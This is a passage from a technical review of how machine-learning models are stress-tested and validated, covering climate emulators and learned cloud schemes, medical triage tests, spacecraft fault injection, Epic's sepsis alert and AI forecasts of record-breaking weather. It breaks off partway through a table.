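The researchers set a baseline CO2 concentration of one, two or four times the 1997 level of about 363 parts per million, and every 30 days they multiplied that baseline by a newly drawn factor between a quarter and four. CO2 could therefore jump to anywhere between a quarter and sixteen times the 1997 level, and a model could not infer the sea's temperature from it.

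They trained one group of emulators on 90 simulated years, 30 of them from these runs, and a control group on 90 years from only the older kinds of simulation. With the new data, the typical error in the 4 °C test fell to 0.22 °C, and the response to quadrupled CO2 closely followed SHiELD's. The control group improved on the earlier versions because of a newer design and a broader mix of data, but still failed the harder tests. Forcing the emulator to conserve energy made little difference once it had the new data. Both groups had the same design and amount of data, which gives some confidence that the random CO2 runs caused the first group's better results, although each configuration was trained only twice.

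The result has two limitations. The new training runs included seas up to about 5 °C warmer than normal, so the 4 °C test combined conditions in a new way but stayed within the range of ocean warming covered in training. In this respect, it is closer to the transfer between ocean basins than to the unseen Category 5 storms. The method also works only for emulators of a physics-based model such as SHiELD, because nobody can observe a world in which CO2 jumps every 30 days.

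An emulator trained on observations therefore needs another approach. In *AIMIP Phase 1*, Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) compared eight AI models from six groups under common rules. The rules barred CO2 as an input because a model can use a steadily rising number as a clock and learn the dates of particular events, such as major El Niños. The models trained on ERA5 data up to 2014, then simulated 1979 to 2024 from observed sea temperatures and sea ice. They reproduced the historical climate about as well as a conventional model, although some underestimated the warming trend. When the organisers made the sea 2 °C and 4 °C warmer, the models' predictions diverged. No observations exist to show which was right, and physics-based models provide only a plausible range. Leaving out CO2 may not completely remove the shortcut, since *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* warns that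 sea surface temperature also has a trend and poses a weaker form of the same risk.

Some emulators pass tests of this kind. In *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026), an ocean emulator trained on a simulated pre-industrial climate recovered the ocean's response to mid-Holocene conditions, when the Earth's orbit was slightly different. Average temperatures in the mid-Holocene differed only modestly from pre-industrial ones, so this is an easier test than future warming.

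Researchers can also test a model in a familiar climate on behaviour it wasn't trained to reproduce. ACE2, a version of ACE trained on ERA5, and NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based core with a neural network, were both trained on forecasts of six hours to a few days. Rucker, Baxter and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator*, ran each model 37 times and compared its trends from 1981 to 2014 with ERA5. Both reproduced the faster warming of the Arctic and did better than physics-based models on warming high above the tropics. But they underestimated the increase in extreme heat in the southwestern United States and missed the drying of arid regions. Most of these years were in the training data, so unfamiliar conditions cannot be the main reason for these errors.

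Baxter, Pahlavan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Atmospheric Circulation Variability in an AI Emulator*, similarly found that ACE2 and NeuralGCM reproduced tropical waves that last days to weeks but not the quasi-biennial oscillation, in which winds high above the equator reverse direction in a cycle of about 28 months. None of the 37 ACE2 runs had a regular cycle, and in NeuralGCM's runs the winds tended to keep blowing in their starting direction. Baxter and colleagues suggest that training does little to correct such slow changes because they contribute almost nothing to the error over six hours. Coarse resolution at high altitude may also contribute, and many physics-based models get this cycle wrong too.

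### Altered questions and triage scenarios in medicine

Developers can stress-test a medical language model by editing the questions it is given. Some edits, such as changing the patient's name or the order of the options, should not affect the answer, while others, such as adding that the patient's chest pain has spread to the jaw, should change it. A test needs both kinds of edit, because a model that ignored the question would pass every test of the first kind. D'Amour and colleagues used the first kind in their kidney-injury experiment when they altered the times of day in hospital records.

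Tests of triage advice, which tells people how urgently they need care, should report errors separately for each level of severity. Suppose a test has 100 scenarios, of which 10 are emergencies, 30 need a doctor within days and 60 need only rest at home. One chatbot tells 5 of the 10 emergency patients to wait and gets everything else right. Another makes only one kind of error, sending 20 of the 60 mild cases to a doctor. The first is right 95% of the time and the second 80%, but the first is more dangerous because it delays care for half the emergencies.

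A designer can then add conditions to each scenario, such as a relative who says the symptoms are nothing to worry about. Four such conditions, each present or absent, give 16 versions of a scenario, and comparing versions that differ in only one condition isolates its effect. Ten emergencies would produce 160 answers, but those answers would still cover only ten different emergencies. If a chatbot got 5 of the 10 wrong, its true error rate on similar emergencies could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Scripted scenarios also leave out what real people type and how they act on the advice, which caused much of the trouble for the volunteers in the study by Bean and colleagues.

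### Searching for failures in spacecraft controllers

A spacecraft controller must handle a long sequence of small disturbances, and there are too many possible sequences to test one by one. Adaptive stress testing uses a search algorithm to look for the most likely sequence that ends in failure. At each step of a simulation, the algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as an error in a sensor reading, and the simulator calculates how the spacecraft responds. The algorithm gets a high score for causing a failure and loses points for each improbable disturbance, so over many attempts it moves towards failures that could realistically happen.

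Suppose sensor errors are independent and normally distributed. An error of x standard deviations then lowers the natural logarithm of the error sequence's probability by x²/2. A controller might fail after one error of 5 standard deviations, which lowers the logarithm by 12.5, or after three consecutive errors of 2 standard deviations, which lower it by 6 in total. The second sequence is about 665 times as likely (e^6.5 ≈ 665), so engineers should fix that failure first. Random simulation would take a long time to find it, because three consecutive errors of at least 2 standard deviations in the same harmful direction occur in only about one of every 85,000 three-step sequences.

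Fault injection tests how a controller handles damage to the computer it runs on. Radiation in space can flip a stored bit between 0 and 1, so engineers flip bits deliberately and observe what the controller does. The effect depends heavily on which bit they flip. If a network stores a weight of 0.5 in the standard 32-bit format, flipping the last bit changes it by about 0.00000006, which is harmless. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which could ruin every later calculation that uses it. A network with a million such weights has 32 million possible single flips, and engineers could perhaps test them all on a fast simulator. It also has about 500 trillion possible pairs of flips, so engineers can test only a sample of those.

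### Conditions that nobody varied

A controlled stress test can find only failures that involve the conditions its designers chose to vary. Adaptive stress testing searches more widely than a person could, but it can only combine disturbances that someone has built into the simulator. If the simulator does not model a sticking valve, the search will never find a failure caused by one. Its ranking of failures also depends on the probabilities engineers assign to each disturbance.

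The same is true of the ACE tests. Clark and colleagues varied CO2 and ocean temperature, so their results don't show how the emulator responds to methane or aerosols, which can change independently of both. They found another problem only when they ran the improved emulator for 1,000 simulated years in each of four steady climates. Three of the runs were stable. In the fourth, water vapour in the stratosphere fell almost to zero in year 506, and the air near the surface then warmed by 1.6 °C over about eight years, although the inputs had not changed. They have not yet found the cause.

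## Machine-learned components run inside a climate model

Faults in a learned parameterisation may appear only in a long simulation, as the ACE emulator's failure did in year 506. Climate modellers therefore follow offline tests with online ones.

### One time step of a coupled run

A climate model divides the atmosphere into columns of stacked grid cells. In a conventional parameterisation, fixed formulas estimate what clouds do inside each column. A neural network can replace those formulas. Zheng, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Workflows in Climate Modeling*, lay out the cycle into which the network has to fit. In outline:

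1. The host model passes the network the state of a column, such as the temperature, humidity and cloud at each level.
2. The network returns rates of change, such as how fast the clouds are warming and drying each level.
3. The host multiplies the rates by the length of the time step and adds the result to the state.
4. The host calculates the other processes, including the winds that carry air into neighbouring columns. The outcome is the network's next input.

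*climt-paraformer* (2026), which describes a learned convection scheme, points out that an offline test misses the build-up of errors described earlier because it covers only the second step. In a coupled run, winds also carry the errors from column to column. A coarse model with 384 columns and a 20-minute time step calls the network about 50 million times in five simulated years.

A network can also learn a real correlation but treat the effect as the cause. Heavy rain and moist air high in the atmosphere occur together, probably because storms carry the moisture up. A network that predicts rain from the high-level moisture will score well offline. Online, moisture that reaches those levels for some other reason can make it produce spurious rain. Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection*, describe this as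 a possible cause of instability. One of their networks, which used temperature and humidity from all levels, crashed its host model after six days. In earlier work, removing the upper levels from the inputs had cured the instability.

### From crashes within days to five stable years

Early results were erratic. Brenowitz and colleagues also compared two networks of identical design that imitated a different cloud model. One ran for several years, while every run with the other crashed within about two weeks. The comparison is confounded because the networks were trained on different simulations and the stable one had been tuned more. Random forests, an older method that averages over training examples, tended to be stable because an average cannot fall outside the range of the examples. A neural network has no such limit, so it can return heating rates of any size once the host climate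 model drifts into unfamiliar conditions.

E3SM-MMF, a US climate model, runs a small, detailed cloud model inside every atmospheric column, which takes a lot of computation. In *Stable Machine-Learning Parameterization of Subgrid Processes in a Comprehensive Atmospheric Model*, Hu, Subramaniam and colleagues (2024) replaced that inner model with a neural network. They reported the first stable five-year run of such a hybrid model with full cloud coupling, meaning that the network also predicted the changes in liquid and ice cloud.

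They tested four designs, with three training variants of each. The simplest networks all crashed within three months. The other designs used a U-Net, which is better at learning vertical structure, and all completed a year. Even so, without physical constraints, the typical temperature error could exceed 10 °C after a few months. The simulated atmosphere had also filled with impossible clouds, including liquid water near the top of the tropical troposphere, where it is far too cold for it. No such clouds existed in the training data, so the network had never learned to remove them.

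Two rules fixed most of this. The first had the network predict only the total amount of cloud and used temperature to split it into liquid and ice. The second deleted any cloud above the weather layer. The temperature error then stayed around 2 °C. In offline tests, the temperature rule clearly helped with liquid cloud at high altitude but made little difference to the overall score, so a developer who looked only at that average would have seen little reason to adopt it.

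An error of 2 °C has to be judged against a baseline, because weather is chaotic and even two runs of the original model diverge. Hu and colleagues therefore compared monthly averages instead of daily weather, and ran E3SM-MMF three more times from the same starting state. Tiny rounding differences made the runs differ by up to roughly 1 °C on the same measure, and even a perfect emulator could not be expected to do better than that.

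### Ten years of ICON from twelve days of data

Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, replaced the cloud microphysics in the climate model ICON with a machine-learned component. Microphysics covers the formation and growth of cloud droplets, ice crystals, rain and snow. The team trained the component on output from a version of ICON with a 5 km grid, fine enough to simulate large storms directly. Such runs need so much computing power that the team used only 12 days of northern winter, averaged onto the host model's 80 km grid.

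The network handles each grid cell separately. It takes in pressure, temperature and six forms of water, and first determines whether any microphysics is happening. In 81% of cells there is none, and the network returns zero. In the rest, it predicts how fast the temperature and each form of water are changing.

The researchers varied the amount of training data and the size of the network, scored each version offline, and measured how long it ran inside ICON without becoming unstable. The offline score is R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

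| Training samples | Adjustable parameters in the network | Offline R² | Stable running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 340,000 | 0.674 | 5 days |
| 1 million | 340,000 | 0.694 | 4 months |
| 5 million | 340,000 | 0.722 | 1.3 years |
| 10 million | 340,000 | 0.733 | 6 years |
| 20 million | 340,000 | 0.742 | At least 10 years |
| 30 million | 340,000 | 0.746 | At least 10 years |
| 20 million | 7,000 | 0.681 | 2 months |
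| 20 million | 23,000 | 0.702 | 9 months |
| 20 million | 88,000 | 0.713 | 2 years |
| 20 million | 1.3 million | 0.741 | At least 10 years |

Sarauer and colleagues conclude that offline skill alone is not a good measure of online stability, but their figures seem to support a narrower claim. Sorting the ten versions by R² also sorts them almost perfectly by running time, with only the pair at 0.713 and 0.722 out of order. The offline score therefore ranked the versions, but it could not be used to tell how much a small difference would matter. The version at 0.674 ran for five days, while the one at 0.742 ran for at least ten years. Only the coupled runs could establish that 0.74 was sufficient. The study also gives a single running time for each version, so some of the gaps may be due to chance.

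Failures could take a long time to develop. In the version trained on 5 million samples, the high latitudes slowly became too cold and the tropics too warm until the model crashed after 1.3 years, so a one-year test run would have finished before the crash.

### Physical constraints

Data and network size were not enough on their own. The most important addition was a rule that no form of water may become negative. If m is the amount of cloud water in a cell, r the network's predicted rate of change and Δt the time step, then

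m(new) = m(old) + r · Δt ≥ 0

Suppose a cell holds 0.10 grams of cloud water per kilogram of air and the network predicts a loss of 0.12 grams during the step. This is a small error offline, at least 0.02 grams, but online the climate model would have to continue with a physically impossible −0.02 grams of water in the cell. The rule sets the amount to zero instead. ICON ran for several years with the rule but crashed within days without it.

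A second rule kept each rate of change within the range seen in training for similar conditions, which gives a neural network roughly the protection that random forests have by construction. With both rules, the model ran for the full ten years. The rules usually intervened at fewer than 0.1% of grid points in any time step, and errors that rare barely change an average over millions of test samples. However, the rules did not make up for poor training. Sarauer and colleagues attribute the short runs in the table to networks that were trained on too little data and broke the limits more often.

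The researchers also tried a third rule, which forced each cell to conserve its total water by spreading any surplus or deficit over the different forms of water. The runs stayed stable, but the clouds got worse because their maxima moved to the wrong places. The conventional scheme conserves water over a whole column, because rain falls from one cell into the next. Conservation within each cell was therefore the wrong constraint, and the final version omits it.

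ICON ran stably with the learned scheme but did not simulate the climate better than with the conventional one. The researchers tuned the model separately with each scheme and compared ten simulated years with observations. Average temperature and rainfall were close to observations in both versions. Average cloud cover was 68.5% with the learned scheme and 64.4% with the conventional one, against an observed 63.5%. The learned scheme also put clouds in the wrong places, and its map of cloud cover had an R² of −0.57, worse than assuming the same cover everywhere. The conventional scheme reached 0.68. The extra cloud made the cooling effect of reflected sunlight 6.9 watts per square metre stronger than observed, a bias the conventional scheme largely avoided. ICON also took three times as long to run with the learned scheme.

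The learned scheme has two fewer parameters to adjust by hand, which counts in its favour. Modellers can use such parameters to make errors cancel, so a conventional model may match observations for the wrong reasons. This makes the comparison a little less one-sided than it appears from the figures, but the result is still not an improvement.

### The ClimSim competition and its sequel

Hu and colleagues had trained their networks on ClimSim, a public dataset of inputs and outputs from E3SM-MMF's inner cloud model. In the summer of 2024, about 700 teams competed on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, to predict the outputs from the inputs. The ranking depended only on offline R². Hundreds of teams beat the U-Net, which raised the question of whether their methods would also do better inside the climate model.

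In *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) took one network architecture from each of the five winning teams and added the U-Net. They trained each of the six architectures in five configurations, with three random seeds per configuration, and ran all 90 models inside E3SM-MMF. All the models used the temperature rule for liquid and ice cloud.

Even offline, the contest had exaggerated the differences between architectures. When Lin and colleagues gave every architecture the same inputs, data preparation and training settings, and compared single networks instead of combinations, the winners' lead over the U-Net nearly vanished. One likely reason is that competitors had handled liquid cloud in the stratosphere, which is hard to predict, by assuming that all of it would disappear within one time step.

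The most informative configuration added inputs such as the network's outputs at earlier steps and the latitude. These raised offline R² for every architecture. Online, the effects went in different directions:

| Architecture | Online with standard inputs | Online with extra inputs |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | Stable | Stable |
| ConvNeXt | Large temperature errors | Among the lowest temperature errors of any model |
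| Pure ResLSTM | Stable | Errors varied more between seeds |
| Encoder-Decoder LSTM | Stable | Errors varied more between seeds |
| Pao Model | Stable | One of three runs finished |
| Squeezeformer | Stable | Crashed within ten days |

Squeezeformer, from the team that won the competition, had the best offline scores of the six. The extra inputs improved those scores further but also made it the quickest to crash. Squeezeformer and the Pao Model contain attention layers, which can connect any two levels of the column, however far apart. Lin and colleagues ask whether these layers learn connections that hold in the stored data but not in a coupled run. With three seeds per version, they leave the question to later research.

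Models that differed only in their seed had almost the same R² offline, but inside the climate model, one Pao Model crashed in the fourth year in a configuration where the runs with the other two seeds did not. This is an example of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described.

With the extra inputs, 10 of the 18 runs ended in the fifth year because the new software connecting the networks to the climate model did not free memory properly. Lin and colleagues identified the fault and judged that configuration on its first four years. Simply counting unfinished runs would have wrongly attributed these early stops to the extra inputs.

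### What offline scores can predict

In the same study, five of the six architectures ran for five years without drifting when given standard inputs, whichever seed the researchers used. A year earlier, Hu and colleagues had reported one design with this stability as a first. Lin and colleagues suggest that stability may be what to expect in this setting, at least with the temperature rule in place.

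Lin and colleagues also found that all the architectures made very similar errors. Offline, the networks added too much moisture near the surface in the tropics and too little higher up. Online, the coupled models all had too little water vapour in the tropics, and they shared other errors in the averages for each latitude. The offline and online errors have different patterns, but Lin and colleagues suspect that the offline errors contribute to the online ones, because small biases build up over many time steps. If so, an offline test that reports average errors by latitude and height would reveal more than a single R², and developers could penalise those errors during training. The shared errors could also come from features the models had in common, such as the temperature rule. The first- and second-placed teams' original predictions did not use that rule, and they lacked some of the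 offline cloud errors.

Other work finds a closer link between offline and online results. Ott, Pritchard and colleagues (2020), in *A Fortran-Keras Deep Learning Bridge for Scientific Computing*, built software that made it easy to move neural networks into climate models, and used it to run more than a hundred networks online. Those with lower offline errors generally did better online. In *climt-paraformer*, the version that used the longest stretch of past conditions was among the weaker ones offline and the worst online.

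These findings are consistent if offline scores can identify weak networks but can't reliably rank strong ones. The ICON results and those of Ott and colleagues cover networks of widely varying quality, and the offline ranking mostly holds when the networks run inside a climate model. The ClimSim sequel compares networks that all did well offline, where changing the inputs or the seed can matter more than the remaining differences in score.

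Brenowitz and colleagues developed a test that falls between the two. They linked a simplified version of a network to the equations for waves in the atmosphere and calculated which waves would grow. Networks with growing waves that travelled faster than 5 metres per second made the full model unstable, while growing waves that stayed in place did not cause a crash. The calculation takes much less computing than a coupled run, and it can identify what is going wrong.

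### A simulation judged against a simulation

A coupled run is a harder test than an offline score, but it is still a simulation. Hu and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both measured success by agreement with E3SM-MMF, so a network that reproduced that model's mistakes would count as perfect. Lin and colleagues did not compare their results with observations, because they aimed to imitate the model. Both studies also used grid cells about 1,300 km across at the equator, which are too coarse to represent weather fronts or tropical rainfall well.

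The ICON study does use observations, but its sea temperatures were fixed in advance. This keeps air temperatures near the surface close to realistic values regardless of the clouds, so the good match in average temperature is weak evidence for the learned scheme. If the ocean could respond, it would probably cool because of the extra reflected sunlight.

None of these coupled runs tested a warmer climate, where the ACE emulators had failed. ClimSim's standard tests also cover only one unchanging climate, as *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) points out. The paper suggests using performance in an unfamiliar season as a stand-in for performance in a changed climate, if the change is strong enough. By that measure, ICON's learned scheme gives some reason for caution. After tuning, its mismatch with observations in January was 0.14 on the study's scale, the same as the conventional scheme's.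 In July, which was not in its training data, the mismatch was 0.47, against 0.21 for the conventional scheme. Sarauer and colleagues suspect that the network had learned patterns specific to January, and propose testing this by training it on data that include July.

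## Checks against independent past records: sepsis alerts and record-breaking weather

Most of the coupled runs compared a learned component with another simulation. External validation instead uses past records, which lets researchers test a model on tens of thousands of patients, or on a year of weather worldwide, without affecting anyone. But they first have to decide what counts as the correct answer. That decision was central to two disputes, one about a sepsis alert and the other about forecasts of record-breaking weather.

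### Epic's sepsis alert at Michigan

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic, which supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals, also supplies a model that scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on records of 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalisations in the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported and the 0.5 expected from guessing.

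The model triggered alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Of the 6,971 alerts, 843 (about 12%) were correct, so staff would have had to check roughly eight patients to find one with sepsis. Sensitivity was 33% and specificity 83%. The alerts did better than chance, but not by a wide margin, since 6,971 hospitalisations picked at random would have included about 463 of the sepsis cases.

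Sepsis was fairly common at Michigan, at 6.6% of hospitalisations. In a hospital where 2% of patients have it, 10,000 patients would include 200 cases. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the model would detect 66 of them and raise about 1,670 false alarms, so about one in 26 alerts would be correct. This is only a rough estimate, because a hospital with less sepsis may also have milder cases, which are harder to detect.

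### Tuning and billing codes

Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, which Epic expects customers to do before relying on the model. Hospitals set different alert thresholds, and published validations have used scores of 5, 6 and 8. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed cases. Changing the threshold doesn't change the AUC, because the AUC is calculated across all thresholds.

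A rough calculation shows that a higher threshold would have made alerts much rarer but not much more reliable. The calculation assumes that the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that the AUC is 0.63. At Michigan's false-alarm rate of 17%, the curves imply a sensitivity of about 31%, close to the 33% observed. If the hospital raised the threshold until only 5% of patients without sepsis set off an alert, the model would catch about 12% of sepsis cases, and about 15% of its alerts would be correct.

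Retraining the model on local patients' data could have improved the AUC, but hospitals could not do this. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as a regression model with fixed coefficients, so the weight it gave to each test result was the same at every hospital.

The other disagreement was about which patients had sepsis. Epic had trained the model to predict billing codes, which hospitals assign after a patient leaves so that they can charge for the treatment. The Michigan researchers relied mainly on clinical criteria, such as test results that indicate failing organs. A hospital assigns a billing code for sepsis only if a doctor recognised it and wrote it down, so a model trained on codes may learn to find patients whose sepsis staff have already noticed. Clinical criteria do not depend on a doctor's diagnosis, but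 they can include patients whose organs are failing for another reason.

The choice can greatly change the result. Suppose 70 patients meet the clinical criteria and 70 have a billing code, but only 40 have both. An alert fires for 35 of those 40, for 5 of the 30 who meet only the clinical criteria, and for 20 of the 30 who have only the code. Its sensitivity is 57% by the clinical criteria and 79% by the billing codes.

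Researchers also have to choose which of a patient's many scores to count. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, earlier validations of Epic's model found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. In many studies of such models, researchers evaluate the predictions once per patient, for instance by using the patient's highest score. If the score rises only after a doctor has ordered antibiotics, they can still count the prediction as a success, although the alert would have come too late to help.

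Counting per prediction has the opposite drawback, because it makes false alarms look rare. Suppose each score for a patient without sepsis has a 1% chance of triggering an alert, and the model calculates 20 scores during the stay. If the scores were independent, about 18% of these patients would have at least one false alarm. Successive scores for the same patient are usually similar, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be several times the 1% per-prediction rate.

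### Later results and a second version

Results from other hospitals suggest that the model's weak performance at Michigan was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the model, covering 922,754 patients or hospital stays, and found an average AUC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). But results differed greatly between sites, and an estimated 99.7% of that variation was due to real differences rather than chance. The average is therefore a poor guide to how well the model will perform at any particular hospital.

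The same meta-analysis found a much smaller gap for another of Epic's models, which predicts unplanned readmissions. Its average AUC was 0.70 in five outside studies, against 0.73 in Epic's own test at one site. This suggests that a model's performance does not always drop sharply at other hospitals. However, three of the five studies raised significant concerns about possible bias, which weakens this evidence.

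Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in November 2022, and it differs on both disputed points. Each hospital trains it on its own patients, and the training target is Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition, instead of billing codes. Epic also replaced the regression with a large set of decision trees.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the new version on 227,091 hospital stays in four large US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, far above the 0.65 average for the old version. The model, the hospitals and the definition of sepsis all changed together, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the increase. The study also found that performance varied widely between institutions and that staff would have to handle a large number of alerts, few of them correct. Because sepsis is uncommon, most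 alerts can be false even when the AUC is high. The study recommends that each hospital validate the model locally and find ways to silence some alerts.

Duke University Hospital built its own system, Sepsis Watch. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* describes how the developers wrote a definition of sepsis that uses only data available during the patient's stay, then trained a neural network on 42,000 stays to predict who would meet it within the next four hours. By this definition, more than 20% of adults admitted through Duke's emergency department develop sepsis, about three times the Michigan rate. At Duke, even an alert with the same low sensitivity and the same specificity as Epic's model had at Michigan would be correct about a third of the time. So a high share of correct alerts at Duke would not show that Sepsis Watch is the better model.

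Tests at other hospitals are more informative. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes a 2025 validation by Valan and colleagues, who ran Sepsis Watch on 205,005 past encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. This is a demanding test of whether a model built at one university hospital works elsewhere. However, an AUC from it is not comparable with Michigan's 0.63, because emergency departments see many people with minor injuries, and almost any model can rank them below someone with sepsis. The Michigan patients were harder to rank because they were all ill enough for a doctor to admit them.

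### Physics-based and AI forecasts of weather records

Weather researchers had a similar argument for much of 2026. The withheld-cyclone tests had shown that one early AI model could not forecast storms stronger than those in its training data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) used past weather to test whether AI models have this problem more generally.

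They defined a heat record as a temperature higher than any in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017, and defined cold and wind records the same way. In 2020, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land outside Antarctica. Each record covers one grid cell at one time, so a single heatwave can produce thousands of them, and the number of independent events is far smaller.

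The physics-based forecast was HRES, the single high-resolution forecast from ECMWF. Its main competitors were the AI models GraphCast, FuXi and Huawei's Pangu-Weather. Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most forecast lengths, and all three AI models had smaller wind errors. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES beat all three at almost every forecast length, with its largest lead in forecasts for the next few days. The results for 2018 were similar.

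The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues thought this looked like a soft ceiling near the most extreme values in the training data. In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Tandon (2026) reports that Fischer called the results a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. Tandon also quotes Leonardo Olivetti, who was not involved in the study, as saying that the three AI models belong to an "older generation" that produces only one forecast at a time.

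### Comparing an average with a single run

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) base their reply, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, on this last point. They argue that the comparison with HRES was not like for like. A model trained to minimise squared error forecasts the average of the possible outcomes, as in the earlier example of a wind that strikes one of two towns. HRES is a single physical simulation of one possible outcome.

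Suppose tomorrow's temperature will be either 38 or 42 degrees, with equal chances, and the local record is 41. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 40, so it never predicts a record. A run of a physical model that comes out at 38 or 42 at random will predict half of the records that occur, but it will also predict a record on half of the days that reach only 38. A researcher who looks only at the days with records will not see those false alarms.

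The reply's point about averaging explains why the AI models predicted too few records, but it does not explain why Zhang and colleagues found that HRES had smaller errors than those models on record days. On days when the temperature in the example reaches 42, the average forecast has a squared error of 4, while a random physical run has a squared error of either 0 or 16, which is 8 on average. If averaging were the only difference, HRES would have had larger errors than the AI models on record days. Either HRES had some other advantage on those days, or the AI models' averages were too low.

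Wessel and colleagues' data suggest another advantage. For more than 80% of the heat records in 2022, HRES was hotter than the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, whereas a run chosen at random from a well-calibrated ensemble should be hotter only about half the time. In 2022, HRES used a finer grid than the ensemble, which may explain some of the difference.

To avoid comparing averages with single runs, Wessel and colleagues compared three ensembles: Google's AI systems WeatherNext 2 (64 members) and WeatherGen (56 members), and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble (50 members). All three forecast temperatures over land in 2022 up to five days ahead. The researchers also tested the physics-based ensemble with a standard statistical correction, which they had fitted to its errors in 2018 and 2019. Many weather services apply such corrections before issuing a forecast.

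They counted how often a heat record was hotter than every forecast in an ensemble. They also used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 otherwise). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the record falls and 0.09 if it does not.

| Ensemble | Heat records above every member | Improvement in Brier score over the uncorrected physics-based ensemble, three days ahead |
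|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | – |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

A simple correction to the physics-based ensemble removes all of the AI systems' large lead in the first column. Much of the ensemble's trouble was that its members were too similar to each other and too cool, which a weather service can correct without AI. The Brier score is better evidence for the AI systems, because it also penalises false alarms and they beat the corrected ensemble on it. The correction went too far, so the corrected ensemble predicted about 1.4 times as many records as occurred, while the AI systems predicted about the right number.

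During the July 2022 heatwave, the temperature in London exceeded every forecast in the uncorrected ensemble, both 36 and 12 hours ahead, while the AI systems gave a substantial chance of temperatures near the observed one. In Brussels, however, the AI systems at first predicted temperatures that were too high.

The study covers one year and one kind of extreme, over land. Both AI systems did better than the uncorrected ensemble in every region, but in Australia and the southern mid-latitudes, WeatherGen's forecasts of records were only 1–2% better. ECMWF has since given its ensemble a finer grid, so the comparison may not hold for the current version. Wessel and colleagues leave open whether AI systems can forecast rarer events beyond anything in the historical record, such as the strongest cyclones.

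### Two versions of the weather in 2022

The comparison also depends on which temperatures count as the true ones. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the estimate of current conditions from which HRES starts each forecast. They repeated the analysis with ERA5, and the two datasets often differed on where and when a record had occurred. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records in 2022 and the HRES starting estimates contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The sepsis data had the same problem, since some patients met the clinical criteria but had no billing code.

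With ERA5 as the reference, the AI systems lost most of their advantage. Their Brier scores on records were better than the physics-based ensemble's in forecasts for noon UTC but worse in forecasts for midnight. Developers had fine-tuned both AI systems on HRES data, so the systems had learned details that ERA5's coarser grid smooths out, such as the temperatures of mountain slopes, and these count as errors when ERA5 is the reference. For 2020, a version of GenCast, the model behind WeatherGen, that Google had trained only on ERA5 beat the physics-based ensemble when ERA5 was the reference but did worst of all the models when HRES was.

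The researchers also checked the forecasts against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. The AI systems again did better, with Brier scores for records 7% to 19% better than the physics-based ensemble's, but their advantage was much smaller than in the main comparison. They missed 50–52% of the station records entirely, meaning that the measured temperature was hotter than anything in their forecasts, against 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. Some of these misses are unavoidable because a station measures one spot and a forecast covers a whole grid cell. This is the best evidence in the study because neither AI system had trained directly on the station data, although both reference datasets include those measurements.

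Zhang and colleagues scored most of the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own starting states, which is common practice. They also compared versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather with HRES using HRES data alone, and HRES still performed better. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) scored the same four models for 2020 on a coarser grid, and their results suggest that the choice of reference made a difference here too. For heat and cold records two days ahead, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors against its own starting states. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors against both references.

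### Misses and false alarms

Zhang later worked with other researchers on a paper about why studies of this question disagree. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared HRES with three AI models that each produce a single forecast, using the same records from 2022 and the same reference data for all four. One of the three was Aurora, a newer model. For heat records, they found:

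| Model | Records missed | Predicted records that did not occur | Records predicted for each one observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
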